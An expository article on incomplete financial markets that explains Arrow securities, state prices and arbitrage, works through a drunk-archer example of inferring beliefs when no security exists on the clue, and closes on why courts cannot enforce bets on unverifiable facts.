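# Incomplete financial markets and unhedgeable events: why some contingencies have no traded security, and what prices then reveal about beliefs

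## Securities, prices and beliefs: the background

A financial market is incomplete when people cannot buy or sell protection against everything that might happen to them. A person can buy a share in a company, insure a house or bet on an election, but nobody offers a contract for many other contingencies. Economists first studied these gaps because they limit how well people can share risks. The gaps also matter to anyone who uses market prices to infer what people believe. They raise the questions of what a price reveals about beliefs and what other evidence is available when no contract is traded.

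Suppose a contract that pays one dollar if it rains in Paris tomorrow, and nothing otherwise, sells for 40 cents. A trader who puts the chance of rain at 60 percent expects to gain 20 cents by buying it, and one who puts the chance at 20 percent expects to gain the same amount by selling it. A risk-averse trader prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payment. Pennock and Wellman (1997), in *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*, proved that such a trader also buys some of the security if their probability for the event is above the price, sells some if it is below, and does not trade if the two are equal.

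The price at which purchases match sales is then a compromise between the traders' opinions. For traders whose willingness to take a given gamble does not depend on their wealth, Pennock and Wellman showed that the odds implied by the price are a weighted geometric mean of the traders' own odds, with more weight on traders who tolerate more risk. Suppose two equally cautious traders put the chance of rain at 80 percent and 50 percent, or odds of 4 to 1 and 1 to 1. The geometric mean is 2 to 1, so the security sells for about 67 cents. If the trader at 80 percent will bear three times as much risk as the other, the price rises to about 74 cents, even though neither trader's beliefs have changed.

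Reading a price as a probability assumes that the security exists and that a dollar is worth the same to traders whether or not it rains. The second assumption fails for a farmer with cut hay lying in the field. The farmer may pay 70 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if it rains, while thinking rain only 60 percent likely, because the dollar would arrive when the hay is ruined and money is short. The hay is an outside stake, meaning wealth or income that a person would gain or lose with the event, apart from the bet.

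### States, events and Arrow securities

Economists describe uncertainty with a list of states. A state is a full description of one way the world could turn out, and exactly one state occurs. An event is a set of states. Rain in Paris, for example, is the set of all states in which it rains there. Border (1984), in *Elementary Asset Pricing Theory*, warned students that the descriptions have to be "incredibly detailed". In the theory, people can disagree only about how likely the states are. It assumes that they agree on what each security pays in each state and on which state has occurred.

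Kenneth Arrow introduced the theory's basic unit in a paper he read in Paris in 1952 and published in French the next year. The English version, *The Role of Securities in the Optimal Allocation of Risk-bearing* (Arrow, 1964), assumes that traders can buy one security for each state, which pays one unit of money if that state occurs and nothing otherwise. Economists now call this an Arrow security. Any other security is equivalent to a bundle of them. For example, a share that pays 2 in a boom, 1 in an ordinary year and nothing in a slump makes the same payments as two Arrow securities on the boom and one on the ordinary year. A person who holds one Arrow security on every state receives one unit whatever happens, so in Arrow's model, where cash earns no interest, the full set must cost one unit.

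Arrow was concerned with how many markets an economy needs. In principle, people could share every risk by trading a separate contract for each good in each state, but with 100 states and 1,000 goods, that takes 100,000 markets. Arrow showed that people can share the same risks with 100 securities and 1,000 ordinary markets for goods, or 1,100 markets in all. As Magill and Quinzii explain in *General equilibrium with incomplete markets*, this works only if traders correctly foresee what every good will cost in every state. Otherwise, they will not know how much money to move to each state.

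Exchanges seldom list Arrow securities, so the important question is whether traders can construct them from the securities that exchanges do list. The payoff matrix shows what the listed securities pay, with a row for each state and a column for each security. A portfolio is a list of holdings, one for each security. A negative holding is a short sale, in which the trader sells a security without owning it and must make its payments. The portfolio's payoff in a state is the sum of each holding multiplied by what that security pays in that state.

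A market is complete when traders can combine its securities to produce any pattern of payoffs across states. Magill and Shafer (1991), in *Incomplete Markets*, define this property as spanning. If the payoffs are written as a matrix with a column for each security and a row for each state, the market is complete when the rank of the matrix equals the number of states. The rank is the largest number of columns of which none is a combination of the others. A second share that always pays double the first adds a column but does not raise the rank.

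A complete market needs at least as many securities as states, and twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to distinguish more than a million states. Nobody should therefore expect to find a complete market. It is more useful to ask which events cannot be hedged, since an incomplete market may still allow some events to be hedged. An event is unhedgeable if no combination of traded securities pays one unit when it occurs and nothing when it does not.

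### Arbitrage and state prices

An arbitrage is a combination of trades that never costs the trader anything, today or in any state, and brings in money at least once. Anyone who prefers more money to less would want as much of it as possible, and their orders would move prices until the opportunity disappeared. Border calls the absence of arbitrage the "Iron Law of Theoretical Finance", but points out that it tacitly assumes everyone regards every state as possible. Suppose there are two states, and one trader is certain that the first will not occur while another is certain that the second will not. The first trader can borrow from the other on a promise to repay only in the first state, and use the money to buy a claim that pays only in the second. This looks like free money to the borrower, but it is really a bet on which state will occur.

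A state price is today's price of one unit of money in one state, in other words the price of an Arrow security, whether or not anyone trades it. If the state prices are q₁, q₂ and so on, and a security pays X₁ in the first state, X₂ in the second and so on, its price P should satisfy

P = q₁X₁ + q₂X₂ + … + q_S X_S,

where S is the number of states. The central theorem of the subject links this equation to arbitrage. A set of security prices allows no arbitrage exactly when there is at least one set of state prices, all of them positive, that satisfies the equation for every traded security at once.

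Half of the theorem is easy to prove. If all the state prices are positive, a portfolio that pays something in at least one state and requires no payment in any state must have a positive cost. Dybvig and Ross (2003) prove the other half geometrically in *Arbitrage, State Prices and Portfolio Theory*. They treat each portfolio's cash flows, today and in every state, as the coordinates of a point. Traders in the model can combine and scale portfolios without fees or limits, so the points form a flat surface through the origin. If there is no arbitrage, no point on the surface has at least one positive coordinate and no negative ones. A standard theorem then implies that some direction at right angles to the surface has only positive coordinates. When these are rescaled so that the coordinate for money today is one, the others are the state prices.

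The theorem guarantees at least one set of state prices. If the market is complete, there is only one. Otherwise, the traded securities give fewer independent equations than there are unknowns, so many sets fit. Every set gives the same price for anything that traders can build from existing securities, but prices for everything else differ between sets. Border notes that one can still use the equation to value an asset that nobody trades, but the answer will depend on which set one picks.

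State prices resemble probabilities because they are positive and, when each is divided by their total, sum to one. Economists call the rescaled prices risk-neutral probabilities because they would be the traders' actual beliefs if a unit of money were worth the same to the traders in every state. Every security's price is its average payoff under these probabilities, discounted for interest. The name misleads people. Dybvig and Ross stress that nobody's beliefs or tastes appear in the theorem, apart from the assumptions that people like more money and agree on which states are possible. Beliefs and tastes have already influenced the security prices that go into the equation.

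### An example with three states

Suppose next year will be a boom, an ordinary year or a slump. A bond costs 1 and pays 1 in every state, so the interest rate is zero. A stock costs 0.9 and pays 2 in a boom, 1 in an ordinary year and 0 in a slump. The last column shows a third security, which is not on sale at first.

| | Bond | Stock | Call option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ordinary year | 1 | 1 | 0 |
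| Slump | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *Price today* | *1* | *0.9* | *0.3* |

With only the bond and the stock, there are two equations for three state prices:

q₁ + q₂ + q₃ = 1

2q₁ + q₂ = 0.9

For any value of q₁, the price of a unit of money in the boom, the second equation gives q₂ = 0.9 − 2q₁, and the first then gives q₃ = 0.1 + q₁. All three prices must be positive, so q₁ can lie anywhere strictly between 0 and 0.45. This puts q₂ between 0 and 0.9, and q₃ between 0.1 and 0.55.

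These limits come from trades that people could make. Suppose somebody offers 0.50 for an Arrow security on the boom. A trader can sell it at that price, spend 0.45 on half a share of the stock and keep 0.05. In a boom the half share pays 1, which is what the trader owes. In an ordinary year it pays 0.5 and the trader owes nothing. A similar trade sets the lower limit on the slump price. If somebody sells the Arrow security on the slump for 0.05, a trader can buy it, short-sell the bond for 1 and buy the stock for 0.9, which again leaves 0.05. In a slump the Arrow security covers the debt on the bond. In an ordinary year the stock covers it, and in a boom the stock pays 2 against a debt of 1. No such trade exists at prices between the limits.

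Six events in this model are neither certain nor impossible: the three single states and the three pairs of states. All six are unhedgeable. The stock comes closest to a security on one of them, "boom or ordinary year", but it pays 2 in the boom, where that security would pay 1. Some payoffs still have an exact price. A payoff of 3 in the boom, 2 in the ordinary year and 1 in the slump must cost 1.9, because one bond and one share together deliver it, and every admissible set of state prices gives the same value.

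Suppose traders can now also buy and sell a call option on the stock, which is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed today. If that price is 1, the option pays 1 in the boom, when the stock is worth 2, and nothing in the other states, so it is the Arrow security on the boom. If the option sells for 0.3, then q₁ is 0.3, q₂ is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and q₃ is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. The payoff matrix now has rank three, so the market is complete, and traders can build the other two Arrow securities. One share minus two options pays 1 only in the ordinary year and costs 0.3. One bond minus one share plus one option pays 1 only in the slump and costs 0.4.

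The option's price added information because the bond and stock prices were compatible with any option price between 0 and 0.45. A security that paid 3, 2 and 1 would have added no information at any arbitrage-free price. The example is simplified in that it holds the old prices fixed when the option arrives. Magill and Shafer show that in an incomplete market, changing the available instruments generally changes what people consume. Their willingness to pay for the older securities may change with it.

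### From state prices to beliefs

The market in the example now has a price for every state. If a unit of money were equally useful to the traders in all three states, these prices would imply that they think a boom 30 percent likely, an ordinary year 30 percent and a slump 40 percent. Otherwise, we can't infer those probabilities from the prices alone.

Consider a trader who is deciding whether to buy a little more money in some state. The cost is the state price. The expected benefit is the probability of the state, multiplied by how much one more unit of money is worth to the trader there, which economists call marginal utility. If the benefit per unit of cost were higher in one state than in another, the trader would shift money toward it. A trader who has finished trading must therefore have the same ratio everywhere. Dybvig and Ross write this as

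π_s u′(c_s) = λ q_s,

where π_s is the trader's probability for state s, c_s is what the trader consumes there, u′ is marginal utility and λ is the same number for all states. Add the equation up over the states and λ drops out, leaving

state price = discount factor × probability × relative marginal utility.

The discount factor is today's price of one sure unit of money next year, which is 1 here because there is no interest. Relative marginal utility is marginal utility in a state divided by its probability-weighted average over all states. The product of the two is the stochastic discount factor, a weight that varies by state and converts a future payoff into a price today.

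Suppose the trader has logarithmic utility, a common assumption under which marginal utility is 1 divided by consumption, and consumes 4 in the boom, 2 in the ordinary year and 1 in the slump. The probabilities must then be proportional to state price times consumption, which is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for the boom, 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for the ordinary year and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for the slump. Dividing each by their total, 2.2, gives the trader's beliefs as 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. The trader thinks a boom more likely than not and gives the slump a chance of only about 18 percent. The slump still has the highest state price, 0.4, because extra money is worth four times as much to the trader there as in the boom.

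Other traders could face exactly the same prices, be equally content with what they hold, and believe something quite different.

| Trader | Consumption in boom, ordinary year, slump | Belief in boom | Belief in ordinary year | Belief in slump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any risk-averse utility | 2, 2, 2 | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Logarithmic | 4, 2, 1 | 55% | 27% | 18% |
| Logarithmic | 1, 2, 4 | 12% | 24% | 64% |
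| More risk-averse (marginal utility 1/c²) | 4, 2, 1 | 75% | 19% | 6% |

The trader in the third row does well in slumps, perhaps by running a debt-collection business. The fourth consumes the same as the second but dislikes risk more, and this difference alone lowers the implied probability of a slump from 18 percent to 6 percent. An observer can identify a belief only if no other belief fits the observations, and more than one belief fits a full set of state prices. Dybvig and Ross list beliefs among the things one can solve the equation for, but doing so requires the person's preferences and chosen consumption as well as the prices.

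Reading state prices as beliefs usually makes the public seem more pessimistic than it is. Dybvig and Ross expect money paid in states where it is scarce, such as a recession or a fall in the stock market, to have a high price relative to the probability of those states, because buying it is a form of insurance.

Researchers disagree about how far beliefs can be separated from utilities. Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage Rationality Equilibrium*, hold that personal probabilities and utilities are inseparable and to some extent indeterminate, and that the observable quantity is their product, the risk-neutral probability. *A Separation of Utility and Beliefs Through Betting Consistency* offers a way to separate them when an analyst can study one person's choices among bets. The analyst looks for a sum of money that lies halfway, in utility, between two others, first using bets on one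 event and then bets on another. If both sets of bets give the same sum, the analyst can recover the person's utility without knowing their beliefs, and then work out the beliefs. This method requires many choices by a known person, which a market price alone does not provide.

### A missing price and a mixed price

Two separate problems make it hard to infer beliefs from prices. A state may have no price, because no combination of traded securities pays in that state alone. Where a price does exist, it may combine how likely traders think the state is with how much they value money in it. A new security can supply a missing price, as the call option did, but it does not separate these two components. They can be separated using knowledge of a trader's wealth and tastes, which cannot by itself supply a missing price.

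Both problems can occur at once. If the option is again not traded, and the trader still has logarithmic utility and consumption of 4, 2 and 1, an observer who knows all of this still cannot determine the trader's beliefs. The prices of the bond and the stock are consistent with the trader assigning the slump any probability from about 5 to about 23 percent, and the boom any probability from nearly zero to about 77 percent.

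When a security is missing, traders may also lack the single price for money in a given state that they would share in a complete market. Dybvig and Ross explain that state prices in an incomplete market are shadow prices, which are each person's private valuations. One trader may value a unit of money in the boom at 0.1 and another at 0.4, while both are satisfied with the same prices for the bond and the stock. Both would gain if the first sold the second a claim to that money for 0.25, but no such contract exists.

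Most of the theory does not try to explain why some contingencies have no traded security. Magill and Quinzii, in their introduction to the collection *Incomplete Markets*, observe that nearly all models take the list of securities as given. Their own explanation starts from opportunism. A seller who owes money if an event happens has an incentive to claim that it did not, so a contract survives only if its benefits exceed the cost of checking and enforcing it. *The nature of incomplete security markets* (2013) likewise ties active trading to enforcement, low transaction costs and enough incentive to exchange. Some contracts fail because too few people want them, the law forbids others, and nobody would be left to collect on a contract that pays if humanity dies out.

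## The drunk archer: a clue on which no bet is sold

Economists who want to measure a belief usually look for a bet that would reveal it. The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey proposed this method in an essay that appeared in 1931. Savage (1972) built a full theory on it in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, and illustrated it with two eggs, one brown and one white. An experimenter asks a person to pick an egg and offers a dollar if it turns out to be good. If the person picks the brown egg, Savage concludes that they think it is more likely to be good than the white one.

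The experimenter also promises to replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens. Without that promise the person would have an outside stake, because a bad egg would mean losing their breakfast as well as the bet. Savage needed one more assumption, that the person would pick the same egg for a penny as for a dollar, and it became a postulate of the theory.

With more than two events, the experimenter needs a full ranking, but a person who has already won their favorite prize can no longer show how they would have chosen between the others. Savage describes a remedy suggested by W. Allen Wallis. The person ranks all the options, the experimenter draws two at random, and the person receives the one they ranked higher. This gives them a reason to rank every option honestly.

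In Savage's theory there is a bet on every event. Eggs suit the theory because anyone can crack them open and see who won the bet. In *Subjective inference*, Mackenzie (2025) works out what an observer can still learn when nobody sells a bet on the event that changed someone's mind.

### The market and the clue

Mackenzie's example is a betting market on an archery competition. Traders bet on where the reigning champion's first arrow to hit the target will land. For any region of the target, they can buy a security that pays $1 if the arrow lands there. The bullseye covers a quarter of the target's area, and the outer ring covers the rest. A security on the bullseye costs 77 cents, and one on the outer ring costs 23 cents.

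One regular bettor, whom Mackenzie calls the agent, has beliefs that match these prices. On the morning of the competition, the agent sees that the champion is drunk and immediately takes an interest in securities that pay if the arrow misses the bullseye. An analyst following the agent's choices can tell that the agent has learned something, but not what the agent has learned.

Nobody sells a security on the champion's drunkenness, since the champion could refuse any test that a court would want. The agent doesn't need a test to believe it, and had thought about the possibility in advance:

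| | Probability beforehand | Chance of a bullseye |
|---|---|---|
| Champion sober | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Champion drunk | 0.2 | 0.25 |

A drunk champion's arrow is equally likely to land anywhere on the target, which is why the bullseye, with a quarter of the area, gets a quarter of the probability. A sober champion aims better, but Mackenzie assumes that the arrow's position within the bullseye, or within the outer ring, is just as random as before. The agent's overall probability for the bullseye before that morning was therefore

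0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.77,

which is also the price. After seeing the champion, the agent puts it at 0.25.

For comparison, Mackenzie describes a second morning on which the clue does have a security. A broadcaster has recorded the contest but not yet shown it, and a friend on the crew tells the agent that the arrow missed the bullseye. The agent's probability for the bullseye falls from 0.77 to zero.

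### What the analyst learns from each ranking

The analyst might observe how the agent ranks securities when they are free, either before the clue (the prior ranking) or after it (the posterior ranking). Or the analyst might observe how the agent ranks them after the clue when each is offered at its current price. Mackenzie calls this last ranking an *inference* because, under two assumptions, it shows how the clue changed the agent's beliefs.

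One assumption is that the agent is risk neutral, and so cares only about the average payment. The agent's probability that the arrow lands in region A is μ₀(A) before the clue and μ₁(A) after it, and the price of the security is p(A). As with the contract on rain in Paris, the expected profit from buying is the buyer's probability minus the price, so after the clue the agent expects a profit of μ₁(A) − p(A).

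The other assumption is that prices equal the agent's prior, so that p(A) = μ₀(A). The expected profit is then μ₁(A) − μ₀(A), the amount by which the clue raised the probability of A. Before the clue, every security had an expected profit of zero, so the agent had no reason to prefer one over another. Any preference the agent shows afterward must come from the clue.

Mackenzie describes the assumption about prices as "rather restrictive", since prices normally also reflect attitudes to time and risk. The assumption matters because without it the analyst could mistake an existing disagreement for a response to new information. If the bullseye security had cost 85 cents while the agent put the probability of a bullseye at 77%, the agent would have preferred the outer ring before seeing anything.

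With both assumptions in place, the two mornings look like this:

| Region | Price and prior | Posterior after the leak | Posterior after seeing the champion drunk | Expected profit after the leak | Expected profit after seeing the champion drunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer ring | 0.23 | 1 | 0.75 | +0.77 | +0.52 |
| Right half of outer ring | 0.115 | 0.5 | 0.375 | +0.385 | +0.26 |
| Right half of target | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
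| Whole target | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bullseye | 0.77 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.77 | −0.52 |

The analyst can work out the agent's prior exactly from the prior ranking alone. Because traders can bet on regions as small as they like, only one set of probabilities fits the agent's ranking of them all. But the agent formed that ranking before the clue arrived, so it contains no information about the clue.

The posterior ranking is more useful. After the leak, the agent regards a security on the bullseye as worthless. The analyst can conclude that the clue left every part of the outer ring possible, but not that it ruled out the bullseye, because the agent may already have thought a bullseye impossible. After the agent sees the drunk champion, the posterior ranking implies that every region is possible. Either the clue had no bearing on where the arrow went, or it concerned something on which nobody sells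 a security.

An analyst who sees both the prior and the posterior ranking can tell whether the clue was an event with a security. In the leak case, the only clue that fits is "the arrow missed the bullseye", ignoring differences over regions to which the agent assigns zero probability. In the drunk case, no region fits. Anyone who learns for certain that the arrow is in some region must lower the probability of every spot outside it to zero, but the agent's probability for the bullseye fell only to 0.25. The analyst can therefore conclude that the clue was an event without a security, provided that the agent updates correctly.

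An analyst cannot distinguish the drunk case from the leak case by the agent's ranking of securities at current prices, however many securities it includes. Each expected profit in the drunk case is 52/77 of the corresponding profit in the leak case, so the agent ranks the securities in the same order on both mornings, with the outer ring first. An analyst who assumes that the clue was some region of the target will infer that every region that lost probability lost all of it, and will guess that the agent found out the arrow missed. After the leak, this guess and the posterior deduced from it are correct. In the drunk case both are wrong, because the agent has learned nothing for certain about the arrow and still gives the bullseye one chance in four. The outer ring is only the region that the clue favored most.

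Knowing the prices themselves would give the analyst the agent's prior, but the ranking would still be consistent with any fall in the bullseye's probability, whether to just below 0.77 or to zero. The analyst's guess of zero is the most extreme of these.

Mackenzie suggests treating the analyst as a stand-in for the price system, which is supposed to absorb what traders know. The market would move toward the agent's beliefs if it raised the price of every region in the outer ring and lowered the price of every region in the bullseye, in proportion to the expected profits above. The ranking gives the direction of each price change but not its size. Mackenzie warns that when a clue affects regions unevenly, a cruder adjustment based only on the agent's favorite security could give the agent new ways to profit.

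### Why a correct update looks like Jeffrey conditionalization

The standard rule for changing one's mind is conditionalization. Someone who learns E should change their probability for A to the probability they previously gave to A and E together, divided by the probability they gave to E. The agent follows this rule exactly, with "the champion is drunk" as E. The analyst cannot see this, because E is not one of the target's regions.

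Inside the market, the agent seems to have followed a different rule, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised for people who cannot say exactly what they have learned. Jeffrey argued that we often can't state anything we have become certain of. He quoted Ramsey, who had noticed the same problem in someone who thinks they perceive or remember something but isn't sure. A person who looks at a piece of furniture in a dim room may come away thinking it is probably green, but be unable to describe the experience more precisely.

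Jeffrey conditionalization starts from a list of events, E₁ to Eₙ, exactly one of which is true. Experience changes their probabilities directly, without necessarily making any of them certain. The probability of anything else is then

μ₁(A) = μ₁(E₁) × μ₀(A given E₁) + … + μ₁(Eₙ) × μ₀(A given Eₙ).

In the archer example, the list has two entries, the bullseye and the outer ring, with new probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. The right half of the outer ring gets none of the bullseye's probability and half of the ring's, so its new probability is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, as in the table.

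The formula gives the right answer only if the experience leaves the conditional probabilities unchanged, a requirement that *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* calls Rigidity. Mackenzie's numbers satisfy it because drink changes only how often the champion hits the bullseye. If drink also made the champion's arrows drift to the left, the agent would think a missed arrow more likely than before to have landed on the left. The two-entry list would then no longer reproduce the agent's beliefs, and the analyst would have to split the target into more pieces.

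Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, asks whether an observer who measures someone's beliefs and finds them shifting in Jeffrey's way should conclude that the person is irrational, and he shows when the observer should not. He starts from a theorem by Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell about when a change of belief could have come from ordinary conditionalization on some event outside the observer's list. If the number of states is finite, it could have, as long as the person has not given a positive probability to a state they previously thought impossible.

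That condition is very easy to meet, so the analyst can conclude that the agent is not irrational but can learn little about the clue. Mackenzie points out that an unreliable tip about the arrow would have produced the same beliefs as the sight of the drunk champion. The agent's odds on a miss were 23 to 77 before the clue and 3 to 1 after it. A rumor about ten times as likely to reach the agent after a miss as after a hit would have moved the odds by the same amount and led to the same bets.

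### Mackenzie's two theorems

Mackenzie's general results concern any ranking of events that has the same basic properties as the ranking at current prices. A ≿ B means that the agent ranks A at least as high as B. The ranking must cover every pair of events and be transitive, so if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. It must also be *separable*, meaning that if C overlaps with neither A nor B, adding C to both does not change their order. As Savage explained it, a consolation prize paid if C happens should not affect whether a person bets on A or B.

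Savage's rankings of free bets must also be monotonic, meaning that an event never ranks below a part of itself. Nobody would turn down a free ticket that pays on the whole target for one that pays only on the outer ring. At current prices, however, the agent prefers the security on the outer ring, because the one on the whole target costs a dollar and can never make a profit. The bullseye ranks below even the impossible event, whose security costs nothing and pays nothing, so Mackenzie drops monotonicity.

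Two technical conditions remain. Under *continuity*, if every event in a shrinking sequence ranks at least as high as A, so does their intersection. Likewise, if every event ranks no higher than A, their intersection ranks no higher than A. Under the *no atoms* condition, every event ranked above the impossible event has a part that ranks strictly between the two. The no atoms condition excludes markets with finitely many states, such as the earlier example with a boom, an ordinary year and a slump. In finite markets, a ranking can meet all of Savage's conditions above and still not match any set of probabilities.

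**Theorem 1.** Suppose the agent does not rank all events equally. The ranking satisfies continuity and no atoms exactly when there is a function μ, itself continuous and without atoms, such that

A ≿ B if and only if μ(A) ≥ μ(B).

The function μ is a *signed measure*, which adds up over regions that do not overlap, as a probability does, but can be negative. Only one such function fits the ranking once it is scaled so that its largest absolute value is 1. For the archer, μ(A) is the share of the outer ring that lies in A minus the share of the bullseye that lies in A. It is therefore +1 for the outer ring, −1 for the bullseye, and 0 for the whole target. Dividing the expected profits in the table by 0.77 for the leak, or by 0.52 for the drunk champion, gives these values and removes the only difference between the two mornings.

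**Theorem 2.** Suppose in addition that the agent ranks the whole set of possibilities, S, level with the impossible event, so that μ(S) = 0. Then there is always a prior μ₀, a posterior μ₁ and an event A\* among those ranked, with μ₀(A\*) strictly between 0 and 1, such that

A ≿ B if and only if μ₁(A) − μ₀(A) ≥ μ₁(B) − μ₀(B), and

μ₁(A) = μ₀(A and A\*) / μ₀(A\*).

In words, the analyst can always explain the ranking by supposing that the agent learned A\* and updated in the ordinary way. The theorem also describes how much freedom the analyst has in doing so. Let H be an event that ranks highest, like the outer ring. Every possible guess A\* is equivalent to H, and the posterior has to be μ₁(A) = μ(A and H). The prior can be any mixture

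μ₀ = (1 − w) × ν + w × μ₁,

where w is any number strictly between 0 and 1, and ν(A) is minus the value of μ on the part of A outside H. For the archer, ν spreads its probability evenly over the bullseye and μ₁ spreads it evenly over the outer ring. The agent's real prior has w = 0.23. An analyst who had not seen the prices could just as well suppose that w was 0.5 and that the agent had originally thought a miss as likely as a hit.

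The extra condition in Theorem 2 holds whenever the ranking includes an event that was certain both before and after the clue, such as the whole target. Theorem 1 also covers narrower rankings. For example, if the analyst saw only how the agent ranked bets on regions of the bullseye, the largest event in the ranking would be the bullseye, which the clue made less likely.

Mackenzie adds that the same analysis applies if somebody does sell bets on the champion's sobriety but the agent can't decide how to rank them. Savage had considered a theory that would allow this kind of indecision, but conjectured that it would turn out to be "a blind alley".

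### How likely did the agent think the clue was?

The analyst may also want to know how probable the agent thought it was, before that morning, that the champion would be drunk. Call this probability c, and call the chances of a bullseye s if the champion is sober and r if drunk. All that the price reveals is that

(1 − c) × s + c × r = 0.77.

Mackenzie's numbers solve this equation, but so do many others. If the agent had put the chance of drunkenness at 0.5 and the chances of a bullseye at 0.9 and 0.64, the price would also have been 0.45 + 0.32 = 0.77. An agent who thought drink made no difference to the champion's aim could have held any view about c. The prices of other regions do not help, since each is an average of the same kind.

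In the example with three states, the absence of arbitrage kept the price of a security on the boom below 0.45. But a security on the champion's drunkenness could sell for anything between 0 and 1 dollar without creating an arbitrage, because the champion might be drunk or sober wherever the arrow lands. To be sure of covering the payment, a seller would have to buy a security on the whole target, which costs a dollar.

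The analyst can do better after seeing the agent's posterior as well as the prior. Whatever the clue was, the agent's prior probability for a region A must have been at least as large as the prior probability that the clue and A would both be true. That joint probability is c × μ₁(A), because μ₁(A) is the probability of A given the clue. So μ₀(A) ≥ c × μ₁(A), and therefore

c ≤ μ₀(A) / μ₁(A)

for every region to which the posterior gives some probability. The smallest of these ratios sets the limit. For the outer ring it is 0.23/0.75, or about 0.31. For the bullseye it is 0.77/0.25, which is more than 3 and so excludes nothing, and every other region has a ratio between these two. A prior probability of 0.5 for drunkenness is now out of the question. Drunkenness would have accounted for a miss 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5 percent of the time on its own, and the agent had put the total chance of a miss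 at only 23 percent.

Every positive value of c up to the limit remains possible, as long as the agent had a suitable opinion of the sober champion:

| Prior probability of drunkenness | Chance of a bullseye if sober |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.771 |
| 0.1 | 0.828 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.943 |
| 0.307 | 1 |

The agent's probability of drunkenness equals the upper bound if the champion never misses when sober. It could also be far lower, and the analyst cannot rule out that the agent thought drunkenness a one-in-a-thousand event. The bound is most informative when the clue changes beliefs a lot. In the leak case it is 0.23/1 = 0.23, the probability that the agent had given to a miss.

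To determine c, the probability of seeing the champion drunk, the analyst also needs to know what the agent would have believed on seeing the champion sober. Huttegger proves that a person's prior must be the average of the posteriors that the possible clues would produce, weighted by the probabilities of those clues. If the agent's probability for the bullseye would have been 0.25 after seeing the champion drunk and 0.9 after seeing the champion sober, then c × 0.25 + (1 − c) × 0.9 = 0.77, so c = 0.2. But if the agent might also have found the champion hungover, with a 0.6 chance of a bullseye, the same price is compatible with any probability of drunkenness from 0 to 0.2.

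The agent never acted on the belief that the champion was sober, because the agent didn't see a sober champion. The analyst could wait for other competitions and hope that the agent's opinion of the champion stayed the same, or ask what the agent would have bet. Savage thought that questions about hypothetical bets were the right way for people to check their own consistency. As evidence of how people actually behave, he considered them a compromise between economy and rigor.

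## Why a court cannot enforce a bet on a fact it cannot establish

The bettor who saw the drunk archer could act on what they saw but could not prove it to anyone else. Suppose two wedding guests, Ada and Ben, disagree about whether the best man will be nervous during his speech, and Ben offers to sell Ada a security that pays $100 if he is. Both know the best man well and will be sitting close enough to tell whether he is nervous. Nobody will film the speech, so a judge settling a dispute will have only their word for what happened.

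Ben owes Ada $100 if the best man is nervous, so he has a reason to say that the man was calm whether or not it is true. Ada has the same reason to say that he was nervous, so the judge learns nothing from either claim. Ada and Ben can work out before they trade how the judge will rule. If the judge expects claimants to prove their case, Ada will never win, so the security is worth nothing to her. If the judge trusts claimants, she will always win, so Ben will not sell the security for less than $100.

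More elaborate questioning doesn't help. The judge might ask both for a statement and announce beforehand how much Ben must pay Ada after each combination of answers. Whatever Ada gains, Ben loses, and both want money just as much after a nervous speech as after a calm one, so they play the same game in either case. John von Neumann proved that every finite game of this kind has a value, which here is an average payment that Ada can guarantee herself whatever Ben does, and that Ben can stop her from exceeding whatever she does. If the value is $30, Ada can expect $30 whether the best man was nervous or calm, so a security meant to depend on his nerves is no more useful to her than a $30 bond.

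Friends settle bets on facts that a court cannot establish, because they value their word or want to keep betting with each other. A stranger on an exchange has less reason to pay, so exchanges do not list securities that depend on such facts.

### Observable and verifiable

Economists would call the best man's nerves observable but not verifiable. A fact is observable if the parties can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to a court or other referee. The distinction became important in economics through research on firms. In 1986 Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart studied businesses that cannot write a contract covering everything that will matter to them. Suppose a supplier could spend money to make a part fit one customer's machines better. Both would see the improvement, but neither could prove it in court, so the contract cannot tie the price to it. Once the supplier has spent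 the money, the customer can refuse to pay extra. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and a supplier who foresees the refusal will not make the improvement. Grossman and Hart argued that ownership can reduce the problem, for example if one firm buys the other and so controls its assets in situations the contract does not cover.

In Hart and John Moore's 1988 model, a court can establish whether the parties traded and how much money changed hands, but not what the good was worth to the buyer or what it cost the seller to make. Most later work on incomplete contracts makes a similar assumption.

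### When checking is possible but expensive

A referee can often establish a fact at a cost. In 1979 Robert Townsend asked what contract people would write if one of them saw the outcome for free and the other had to pay for an audit. For example, a borrower needs $65 for a project that will bring in $40, $80, $120 or $160, each with probability 1/4. The borrower will see how much it brings in, but the lender must pay $8 for an audit to find out. Both are risk neutral and there is no interest. The lender accepts any contract that returns $65 on average after audit costs.

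If the borrower owed $60 after one unaudited report and $90 after another, he would always make the first report. All unaudited reports must therefore lead to the same payment, R. The lender cannot leave a report of $40 unaudited, because the borrower could then always make that report and pay $40 at most.

The cheapest solution is for the borrower to owe a fixed sum, and for the lender to audit only when the borrower fails to pay it, and then to take everything. The lender breaks even if

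¼ × (40 − 8) + ¾ × R = 65,

which gives R = 76. A borrower with $80 or more pays the $76, since a false claim of poverty would lead to an audit and the loss of everything. In other words, the best contract is an ordinary loan. Compare it with a contract that gives the lender a percentage of whatever the project earns. The lender would have to audit every report except $160, which nobody would make falsely. Audits would cost $6 on average instead of $2, and the lender would need 71 percent of the earnings to break even. The borrower would keep $29 on average, against $33 with the loan.

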